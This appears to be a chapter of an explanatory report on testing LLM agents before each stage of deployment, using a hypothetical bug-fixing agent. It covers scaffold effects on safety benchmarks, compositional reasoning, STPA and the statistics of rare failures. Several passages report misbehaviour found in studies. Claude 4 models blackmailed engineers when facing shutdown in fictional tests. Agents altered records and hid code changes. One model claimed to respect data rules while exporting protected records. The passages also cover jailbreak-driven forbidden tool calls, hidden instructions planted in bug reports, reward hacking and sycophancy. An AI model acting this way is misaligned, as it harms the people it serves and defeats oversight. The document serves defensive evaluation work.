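The researchers acknowledge that some of this is familiar. Programmers have long tested software whose behaviour depends on unpredictable timing, and robot builders have long tested machines in changing surroundings. They consider three things new or much worse: an open-ended choice of actions, interfaces in ordinary language that can change meaning without notice, and memory that makes behaviour depend on history. The five mismatches don't cover everything that can go wrong, since none concerns models that recognise when they are being tested.

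Mirto and colleagues assigned each paper a main subject. They found 105 mainly about how agents behave on tasks and only 14 mainly about whether evidence remains valid over time. A second reviewer, working independently, counted 10 in the latter group. Change over time had the fewest papers under either reviewer's labels. These counts don't measure how good the methods are, and a single reviewer chose which papers to include.

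That is a serious gap for anyone building in stages, because the evidence a gate relies on can go out of date. An agent can pass every test in March and be a different system by June, even if every test was right at the time. Mirto and colleagues argue that teams should say in advance which changes invalidate earlier results. The bug-fixer's team might rerun all tests after a model update, rerun the tests that involve a particular tool after that tool changes, and rerun a sample each month even without a known change.

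### What ordinary testing still does well

Developers can still write ordinary tests for most of an agent's code. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. Today's agents are built differently, but the bug-fixer's scaffold consists of parts with clear requirements, such as the permission check, the step limit, the log and the code that reads the model's tool calls.

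Engineers can test these parts without running the model. They replace it with a script that produces chosen outputs, including the worst ones they can think of. The script might output a request to edit the payment code or repeat the same command forever. The scaffold should block the edit and stop the loop at the step limit. These results hold for any model that produces those outputs, so a model update doesn't invalidate them.

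Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break something to see how the system responds, also works well at the boundary between the scaffold and its tools. An engineer can crash the test runner halfway through a run and check that the scaffold reports an error instead of treating an empty list of failures as a pass. Mirto and colleagues also recommend keeping change control for model and tool versions, along with contract tests, which check that a tool still accepts and returns data in the agreed format.

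A team that grows a system from a prototype has a particular reason to keep up this work, because each experiment can leave behind unused code that can still run. Sculley and colleagues give the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. In the bug-fixer, this might be a setting left over from the first month that skips the permission check. An ordinary coverage report would probably show that no test had ever run the code behind it.

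## Do safety results for the parts hold for the whole agent?

By now, the bug-fixer's team could have good test results for every part of the agent. The permission check refuses edits outside the login folder, the report reader usually ignores hidden instructions, and the model turns down harmful requests in chat. But these results don't show that the assembled agent is safe unless each part gets what it needs from the others.

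### When results for parts add up

Engineers can combine results for separate parts through assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed mainly for programs whose parts run at the same time. Each part has a contract: if certain assumptions hold, the part guarantees a certain result. The simplest rule for two parts is:

- If A holds, part 1 guarantees B.
- If B holds, part 2 guarantees C.
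- Therefore, if A holds, the two parts together guarantee C.

Suppose the team wants to show that the bug-fixer never changes a file outside the login folder.

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | The agent has no other way to write files | Every proposed edit goes to the path resolver |
| Path resolver | Nobody changes the links between folders during the edit | The permission check receives the file's true location |
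| Permission check | The location it receives is the true one | Only edits inside the login folder reach the file writer |
| File writer | Every edit it receives has passed the check | It changes only the file at that location |

The first two assumptions concern the agent's surroundings, so the team has to establish them separately. The agent's parts satisfy the rest. The model doesn't appear in the table because the argument doesn't depend on how it behaves. The other parts keep any edit the model proposes inside the folder, so the result still holds after a model update.

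The argument fails if someone gives the agent a command line that can also write files. All four parts would still pass their tests, but the scaffold's assumption would be false.

Safety results for the parts can also fail to hold for the whole agent when they rest on circular assumptions. Suppose the reviewing program skips the slow tests on the assumption that the merge module runs them, and the merge module skips them on the assumption that the reviewing program already has, so neither runs them. A circular argument is sound only if it has a starting point, for example a proof that each part keeps its guarantee for one more step as long as the other has kept its own so far.

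### Why a learned part breaks the chain

Permissions can't stop the model from writing a dangerous patch inside the login folder. To rule that out, the team would need a guarantee such as "if a bug report contains a hidden instruction, the patch writer ignores it". Tests of a learned component can't provide that guarantee, because they only measure its success rate on the reports the testers used.

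Success rates are also hard to combine. Suppose that, in separate tests, the report reader passed on 5% of hidden instructions and the patch writer obeyed 10%. Multiplying the two suggests that 0.5% of attacks will succeed. But the testers gave the patch writer raw bug reports, in which a hidden instruction looks out of place. In the assembled agent, the same instruction arrives in a tidy summary from the report reader. If the patch writer obeys 60% of those, 3% of attacks will succeed, six times the estimate, even though each test was accurate for the inputs it used. Retraining the report reader could change the summaries, which is an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

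### The same models in different scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a model's safety scores change when the model answers the same questions inside different scaffolds. He tested six models from February 2026 on four benchmarks:

- **BBQ:** 800 questions about short passages, which test for social bias. When a passage doesn't contain the answer, the model should choose "unknown".
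- **TruthfulQA:** 817 questions that people often answer with a common misconception.
- **XSTest and OR-Bench:** 500 requests, of which a model should answer 375 and refuse 125.
- **Sycophancy:** 500 opinion questions from users who push towards a particular answer. The score is the share of answers that resist the pressure.

Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. In ReAct, it reasoned in a loop and could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers. The workers saw only their own sub-questions, while the final call also saw the original question.

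Gringras registered his main hypotheses before collecting the data and scored 60,112 responses. On average, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe by the benchmarks' definitions, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points, or one extra failure for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of the direct answers, a margin Gringras had decided in advance to treat as practically no difference.

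The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | All benchmarks, direct | Change with map-reduce (points) | Sycophancy, direct | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no data | no data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | −4.2 |
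| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | +18.8 |

The average sycophancy score (higher means less sycophantic) rose by only 0.4 points with map-reduce, but Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 and Llama 4 rose by 18.8 on the same questions. Opus 4.6 scored best when answering directly but third best with map-reduce, so a developer who chose it for its direct score could have ended up with a more sycophantic system than expected. Gemini has no sycophancy results because the provider had served a different version of the model.

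The sub-questions may explain part of this. About half of the sets Opus 4.6 wrote mentioned the user's political leaning, values or opinions. The model resisted the pressure in 18.7% of those cases and 46.0% of the others. This is a correlation that Gringras looked for after seeing the results, so it doesn't establish the cause.

The multi-agent scaffold also changed more than its average shows. BBQ accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose passage contained the answer, while it rose slightly on questions where "unknown" was right. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls at four and changed only the review instructions. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and strong warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. With mild instructions, the same four calls changed BBQ accuracy by less than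 4 points. The wording of a critic's prompt can therefore affect scores more than the number of calls.

### What the scores measure

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually removed the answer options before passing the questions to the workers. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, he found signs of options in half of the prompts to the splitting step but in at most 4% of the prompts at any worker position. The final call had the options but had to choose between them using answers that the workers had usually produced without them.

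Gringras then gave the options back to the workers on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. Opus 4.6's safe answers had fallen from 189 to 157 with map-reduce, and rose to 186 once the options were restored. Restoring them recovered 66% of the loss for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. Losing the options is therefore a good explanation for much of the drop on these two benchmarks. It may not be the whole explanation, since the new worker prompts also told the model to consider the options.

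The format of a question can change a safety score even when no scaffold splits the question up. On 70 matched sycophancy questions, models resisted the pressure in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of free-text answers. Some of this 19.6-point gap may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and an LLM judged the free-text ones.

These results are benchmark scores, not measures of harm in use. None of the agents could edit a file or send a message, so the bug-fixer's team can't assume that map-reduce would increase harmful actions by 7.3 points. Scores also depend on small details of the scaffold. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a version built with the LangChain framework, in which workers could see the original question, lost only 4.

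Gringras also built most of the test software with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Leaving that model out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points but doesn't remove it. He estimated the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That is far too uncertain for a release decision. The study's most useful lesson for developers is to test the exact combination of model, prompt and scaffold they plan to use.

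### Refusing in chat and refusing as an agent

For the bug-fixer, the important question is whether a model that refuses to do something harmful in chat will also refuse when it has the tools to do it. Gringras cites a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training based on human feedback failed to prevent misaligned behaviour when a model moved from chat to agentic tasks. The misalignment came from reward hacking (getting a high training score by cheating), so the result doesn't show how often ordinary safety training fails this way.

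Several 2026 studies tested more directly whether models that are safe in chat are also safe when they act. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in fields such as finance and medicine and recorded 17,420 runs. Most runs included a request for data the model should not access, often with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around safety training. The researchers scored the model's words separately from its tool calls. In one run, a model said it had to follow data protection rules even as it requested and exported the protected records.

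With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of these runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Most of the difference came from how often the models used tools. Sonnet 4.5 called no tool in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. These lower rates are more relevant to the bug-fixer, which can't do its job without tools.

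When the prompt encouraged GPT-5.2 to use tools, 211 of its 266 refusals came with a forbidden call. Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they seem, because the researchers scored the final message. A model could request the data, see that it was sensitive and only then refuse to share it. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls, and an agent may well refuse after its call is blocked. Still, a company that wants to keep an agent away from its password file would count the first request as a failure.

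*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools. The five open-weight models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, refused 44% to 76% of harmful requests in chat. Once the models had tools, 10% to 52% of those refused requests led to an unsafe tool call. Command R had the lowest rate. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. The researchers also reworded the requests to mention specific tools, which may explain part of the gap.

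They then looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and a weak pattern predicted unsafe calls fairly well. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling tools. The weaker pattern is therefore only part of the explanation.

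*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) describes a similar gap when current frontier models control robots, though with small samples and only one wording for each task.

### Chat training that did carry over

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers when faced with shutdown in fictional tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tool use.

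The researchers first trained the model on scenarios that resembled the tests. Examples in which the model behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. A much smaller set of chats, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice without tools, did equally well. Adding tool descriptions to other chat training also helped, although the model never needed the tools.

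Chat training can therefore improve how a model acts as an agent, at least in Anthropic's tests of its own models. But a good score on one agentic test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail test. Yet Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios similar to that test, misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from it. In follow-up work with new simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

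*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that developers can't make actions safe through training. Whether an action is harmful depends on whether the agent has more authority than the user granted, and the model's input text doesn't contain that information. A command to delete old accounts may be fine from the database manager but harmful from a stranger. The paper recommends giving the agent the least access it needs and enforcing that limit outside the model. Anthropic's results suggest that the claim about training is too strong, since training clearly reduced some harmful actions. But the argument explains why no test of the model alone can settle whether a particular action is authorised.

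### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, made a similar argument long before LLM agents existed. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. An accident can happen even when every part does what its designers specified.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the software mistook a brief signal from the unfolding landing legs for a touchdown and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the software's requirements didn't mention the false signal, so making either part more reliable wouldn't have helped.

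Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It treats accidents as failures of control, and analysts use it to work out how a controller, such as a person or a program, could take an unsafe action. The bug-fixer's team could apply STPA's four steps to merging a patch.

**1. Define the losses, hazards and constraints.** The loss is that an outsider gets into a customer's account. The hazard is that the company's main code contains an unreviewed login change. The resulting constraint is that the agent may merge only the exact patch an engineer approved.

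**2. Draw the control structure.** The agent writes a patch and sends it to the engineer, who sees the changes and test results and can approve the patch. The agent then asks the merge module to add the patch to the main code. The merge module looks up the approval and reports back whether the merge succeeded.

**3. Find the unsafe control actions.** STPA considers four ways in which an action can be unsafe.

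| Type | Example for merging |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take a necessary action | The agent never merges an urgent repair, and the login page stays open to attack |
| The controller takes an action when it is unsafe | The agent merges a patch that differs from the one the engineer approved |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent merges before the tests finish |
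| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The merge stops after updating the website but before updating the server |

**Step 4 is to work out how it could happen.** In the second row's case, the engineer approves a patch, and a late test then fails because of a formatting mistake. The agent fixes the formatting and also rewrites the password check to make it simpler. The merge module finds the earlier approval for this bug report and accepts the new version. Unreviewed login code is now in the product, even though the agent fixed the failing test, the engineer reviewed the patch she saw, and the merge module found the approval it was designed to look for.

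The same unsafe action can have other causes. Compaction may drop the fact that the approval covered an earlier version. A second agent may edit the patch after the review, or an attacker may add an instruction to the bug report once the engineer has stopped reading it.

One change to the merge module can stop all of these. When the engineer approves a patch, the module stores a digital fingerprint of it, which changes if even one character of the patch is altered. Before merging, the module recalculates the fingerprint and rejects the patch if the two differ. The team can test this by replacing the model with a script that edits every patch after approval. The constraint no longer depends on the model, so the team can again use assume-guarantee reasoning for this part of the system.

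STPA doesn't estimate how likely an accident is, and the team can still overlook a scenario. The team also has to work out what each controller believes about the situation, which is fairly easy for an ordinary program and much harder for an LLM. In this example, the fingerprint gives no protection if the engineer approves a bad patch, so the team should repeat the analysis for the approval step. They might find that the engineer often reads only the agent's summary of the changes.

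### What to retest after a change

When something changes, it is useful to ask which test results relied on it, including results for other parts. Tests of specified components remain valid as long as their code and assumptions stay the same. The team has to repeat behavioural tests on the complete agent, with the prompt, tools and permissions it will actually have.

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
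| Model | All capability and behavioural safety tests of the complete agent |
| Prompt | All behavioural safety tests, even if the new text concerns only style or helpfulness. Include changes to a reviewer's or critic's instructions |
| Tool | The tool's own tests, attempts to misuse it, and the STPA table for each new action. Also check what the agent can do by combining it with existing tools |
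| Memory | Long runs that pass through compaction, and new sessions that start with old notes. Plant an early warning and check that the agent still follows it at the end, then plant a hostile note and check that the agent ignores it |
| Permission | The code that enforces the limit, every safety argument that relied on the old limit, and the behavioural tests involving the newly allowed action |
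| Number of agents | All safety tests of the complete agent at the new number, plus a trace of which instructions and facts reach each agent |

The evidence is strongest for prompts. In the study by Cartagena and Teixeira, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs when the prompt stressed safety and in 16% when it encouraged tool use. Even the steadiest model, Sonnet 4.5, varied by 21 points across prompts. The team should also check why a score improved. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 21% to 50% when the prompt encouraged tool use, mainly because it unexpectedly made fewer tool calls. A bug-fixing agent whose score improved this way would also fix fewer bugs.

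For permissions, the team should keep a record of blocked attempts. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent says, what it attempts and what it causes, and warns that external limits can hide the fact that an agent is still attempting forbidden actions. Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable drop in forbidden attempts when software blocked them, although their test could have missed a drop smaller than about 10 points. The blocking did reduce how often personal data appeared in answers, by 6 to 31 points with a neutral prompt. If the bug-fixer's log shows 40 blocked attempts to open the payment code and the team then lifts that limit, it should expect the next attempt to succeed.

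The rule for memory is based on failures that developers have described, such as lost warnings, because none of these experiments changed an agent's memory and measured the effect on safety. The best evidence on the number of agents is Gringras's work with a critic and with map-reduce, but it involved two agents or a handful of calls, so a team can't use it to predict how fifty bug-fixers would behave together.

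Teams often make several of these changes at once, for example by rewriting the prompt to suit a new model. They should then test the new model with the new prompt, because good results from testing each change separately don't cover the combination the company will use.

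## How much testing does a stage need before the next?

Suppose the team has tested the complete bug-fixer in 300 runs, seen no unsafe action, and now wants the agent to handle 10,000 real bug reports. The 300 clean runs can't rule out about 100 failures in the next 10,000, and the number could be higher if many of those runs were on the same few bugs.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a run goes wrong, and assume the runs are independent. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli (1993) use the same reasoning in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to get the chance of at least one failure, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

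To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably possible, set the chance of a clean test at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the bound is 1%. An agent that fails in 1% of runs would pass such a test only about 5% of the time, but if it did pass, it would still fail about 100 times in the next 10,000 runs.

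The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass the test 74% of the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from an agent that never fails.

A test can still be useful if a few runs fail, but it then needs more runs to support the same claim.

| Failures in n runs | 95% upper bound | Bound with 300 runs | Runs needed for a 1% bound |
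|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 775 |

The team should choose a row before it starts testing. If it repeats the 300-run test until one has no failures, an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

### How much larger the next stage can be

If the test has n runs and the next stage has k times as many, multiplying kn by the upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate gives up to 3k expected failures that the test did not rule out. This number doesn't depend on n. A next stage of the same size could have three expected failures, and one ten times larger could have about 30, whether the test had 300 runs or 300,000.

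Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. They modelled an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails. If the program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should put the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing at t₀/(t₀ + t), so it has only an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. If the next stage is k times as long as the first, the chance of completing it without a failure is 1/(1 + k).

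| Growth factor (k) | Expected failures not excluded | Chance of a clean next stage | Steps from 300 runs to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 25% | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 9% | 4 |
| 33 | 100 | 3% | 3 |

Smaller growth factors are safer but take more stages. But the failures only add up if nobody intervenes. At a failure rate of 1%, the first failure comes after about 100 runs on average, and a team that notices it can pause the agent before many more happen. A large growth factor is therefore easier to justify when people can quickly see and reverse the failures, as they usually can with a broken build but often can't with a leaked password.

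### Ten runs on the same bug

Suppose the 300 runs covered only 30 bugs, with ten runs each. If a bug report misleads the agent once, it will probably do so again, so a tenth run on that bug provides less information than a first run on a new one. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar effect among programs that separate teams write for the same job. When one program fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so the others are more likely to fail on it too.

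Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If m runs on the same bug have correlation ρ, and a single run has variance σ², the variance of their average is:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first part is the variance for m independent runs. The second part is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates that variance. With ten runs per bug and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs then give only as much information as about 300/5.5 ≈ 55 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. A failure rate that high would mean about 550 failures in the next 10,000 runs.

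| Test, with correlation 0.5 | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 bugs, once each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 150 bugs, twice each | 300 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 30 bugs, 10 times each | 300 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 bugs, 100 times each | 3,000 | 59 | 5.1% |

Running the same 30 bugs ten times as often hardly lowers the bound, so the team should spend its budget on more bugs.

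The correction is approximate, and the correlation is hard to know because a test with no failures can't show whether failures tend to cluster on particular bugs. The team can estimate the correlation from failures of earlier versions, or assume the worst case and count each bug once, which gives a bound of about 10% for 30 bugs.

### Safe once and safe every time

Repeated runs do help to show how consistently the agent behaves on a particular bug. If each run is safe with probability s, and the runs are independent, two different measures are possible for k tries:

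- **At least one safe run:** 1 − (1 − s)^k
- **Every run safe:** s^k

The first measure can suit capability tests, but safety usually needs the second, because one run that leaks a password does harm even if the other ninety-nine are harmless. An attacker can also keep trying. If the agent resists a hidden instruction 99% of the time, an attacker who files 100 such reports has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

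There are exceptions. If testers want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, one success in many tries shows that it can. A system with several alarms also needs only one to go off, although they may all miss the same problem.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much repeating a request raises the chance of a harmful answer. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get people's banking details. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

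More samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. These models are much weaker than the ones in current agents, and they were only answering questions, so the percentages may not apply to the bug-fixer. But a team that chooses between two models after one run per task could also misjudge which is safer.

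### Forecasting failures that the test did not show

Counting failures treats every clean run as equally good, even if some came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the prompt produces the unwanted behaviour.
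2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer prompts, such as the worst one in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a predictable pattern even when the rest don't.

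Suppose the team tests 1,000 bug reports. The riskiest 1% each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of making the agent leak a password, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. These chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the reports become ten times rarer. The fitted line continues this pattern, giving exponents of about −2.67 and then −1.78 for the next two tenfold steps. The team could therefore predict, without seeing any leaks, that the worst of 10,000 reports would have about a 1 in 460 chance of causing one, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

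Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk from the worst request, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. Many of the probabilities were so small that even errors of this size made little absolute difference.

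The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a team to expand too soon.

The method assumes that the deployment prompts are of the same kind as the test prompts, and that the test is large enough to show the pattern among the riskiest prompts. Attackers who adapt to the agent can make the first assumption false. Jones and colleagues checked the method only on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They could usually calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation than sampling answers. An unsafe action by the bug-fixer may follow dozens of tool calls, so its team would have to run it many times on each report to estimate the chance of such an action.

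### Later methods

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure rare failures with fewer samples. They adjust the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model, and then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each such answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. 500 samples can then be enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

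*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability. This matters for red-teaming, in which testers search for inputs that make a model fail. They may find a hidden instruction that works on the bug-fixer without learning how often customers' reports would contain anything like it.

OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took conversations from an earlier model's real use, removed that model's last answer and had a new model answer instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new answers and compared these predicted rates with the rates after release. The simulated conversations also looked much more like real use to a model than ordinary tests did.

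Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 came when predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. On their main measure, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the ones a team most needs to predict.

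The study used about 700,000 conversations. If a failure never appears in a sample that large, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 233,000 on its rate. Williams and colleagues claimed only that they would detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur at least once in about 35,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit needed ten examples to notice a new behaviour, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million.

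The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. This problem is harder for agents because their tools depend on files and services that change. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's coding agent, a second model simulated the results of tool calls. When the second model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only services, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without this information, the figure was 11.6%. The bug-fixer's team could copy this approach by replaying its earlier reports with a new model in a sandbox.

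Researchers are still working out how to measure the rarest failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that deployment simulation becomes less precise as events become rarer. The paper instead searches for inputs that cause severe failures and estimates how often they would occur.

### Failure rates too low to test

Suppose the company can accept at most one password leak in a million runs. By the rule of three, it would need 3 million runs without a leak to support the claim that the system meets that limit. At 1,000 runs a day, this would take more than eight years.

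Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If one copy were tested, the first failure would take more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the common faults show up first and the rest are rarer. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose total testing time grew almost twelvefold while its average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they argue that only a long failure-free period afterwards can provide confidence in it. The bug-fixer's count of clean runs should therefore go back to zero after a fix to the model or its prompt, since this can change the agent's behaviour on every report.

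A good record at earlier stages is encouraging, but it can't make up for a short test when a system must fail no more than once in a million runs. Littlewood and Strigini examined a similar argument about development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects and there is no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, four successful stages would give the bug-fixer only a 5 in 6 chance of succeeding at the fifth.

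A team can design the system so that its safety doesn't depend on such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that never allowed a plant's designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For the bug-fixer, the team can keep the password file out of the agent's reach, so that a single bad decision by the model can't leak it.

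Twenty years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that the basic message still held, but that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then become more important. For example, if the scoring misses 40% of the bug-fixer's unsafe actions, n runs with no detected unsafe actions only bound the rate of detectable ones at 3/n. The bound on all unsafe actions is 3/n ÷ 0.6 = 5/n, and more runs can't reveal this weakness in the scoring. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

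### When the next stage is different

All of these calculations assume that the next stage resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that in 1993 nobody could use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Williams and colleagues give a similar warning about sudden changes in what a model can do, such as those that come from new tools.

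The mix of tasks matters too, because the overall bound of 1% applies only to the test's mix of bugs. Suppose only three of the 300 test bugs involved the payment code, but the next stage will contain 2,000 payment bugs. Three clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 63%, or about 1,260 failures. The team should either test a few hundred payment bugs or leave them out of the next stage.

A new permission creates a harder version of the same problem. If the agent has never had network access, its 300 clean runs provide almost no evidence about how it will use that access. The team should therefore avoid greatly increasing the number of runs when it adds a permission. The agent should first use each added permission in a new, small test.

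### A sample gate for the bug-fixer

Suppose the bug-fixer has been working in a sandbox on copies of old bugs. In the next stage, it would propose patches for real reports, but an engineer would still do the merging. The following gate is an example, and a real team would set the numbers according to the harm it could tolerate.

The team first defines a serious violation as any attempt by the agent to open the passwords, edit a forbidden folder, weaken a test or follow a hidden instruction, even if software blocks the attempt. A wrong patch is an ordinary failure. The company's two hundred old bugs aren't enough for this gate, so the team adds other realistic ones.

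| Part of the gate | Runs | Permitted failures | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 600 different bugs, once each | No serious violations | A violation rate below 0.5% |
| Patch quality | The same 600 runs | 60 wrong patches | A rate of wrong patches below about 12% |
| Attacks | 300 different reports with hidden instructions, once each | No serious violations | A violation rate below 1% for attacks of these kinds |
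| Consistency | The 30 riskiest tasks, 10 more times each | No serious violations | No single task causes violations more than about a quarter of the time |
| Scoring | 60 known violations hidden among the logs | None missed | The scoring misses fewer than 5% of violations like these |

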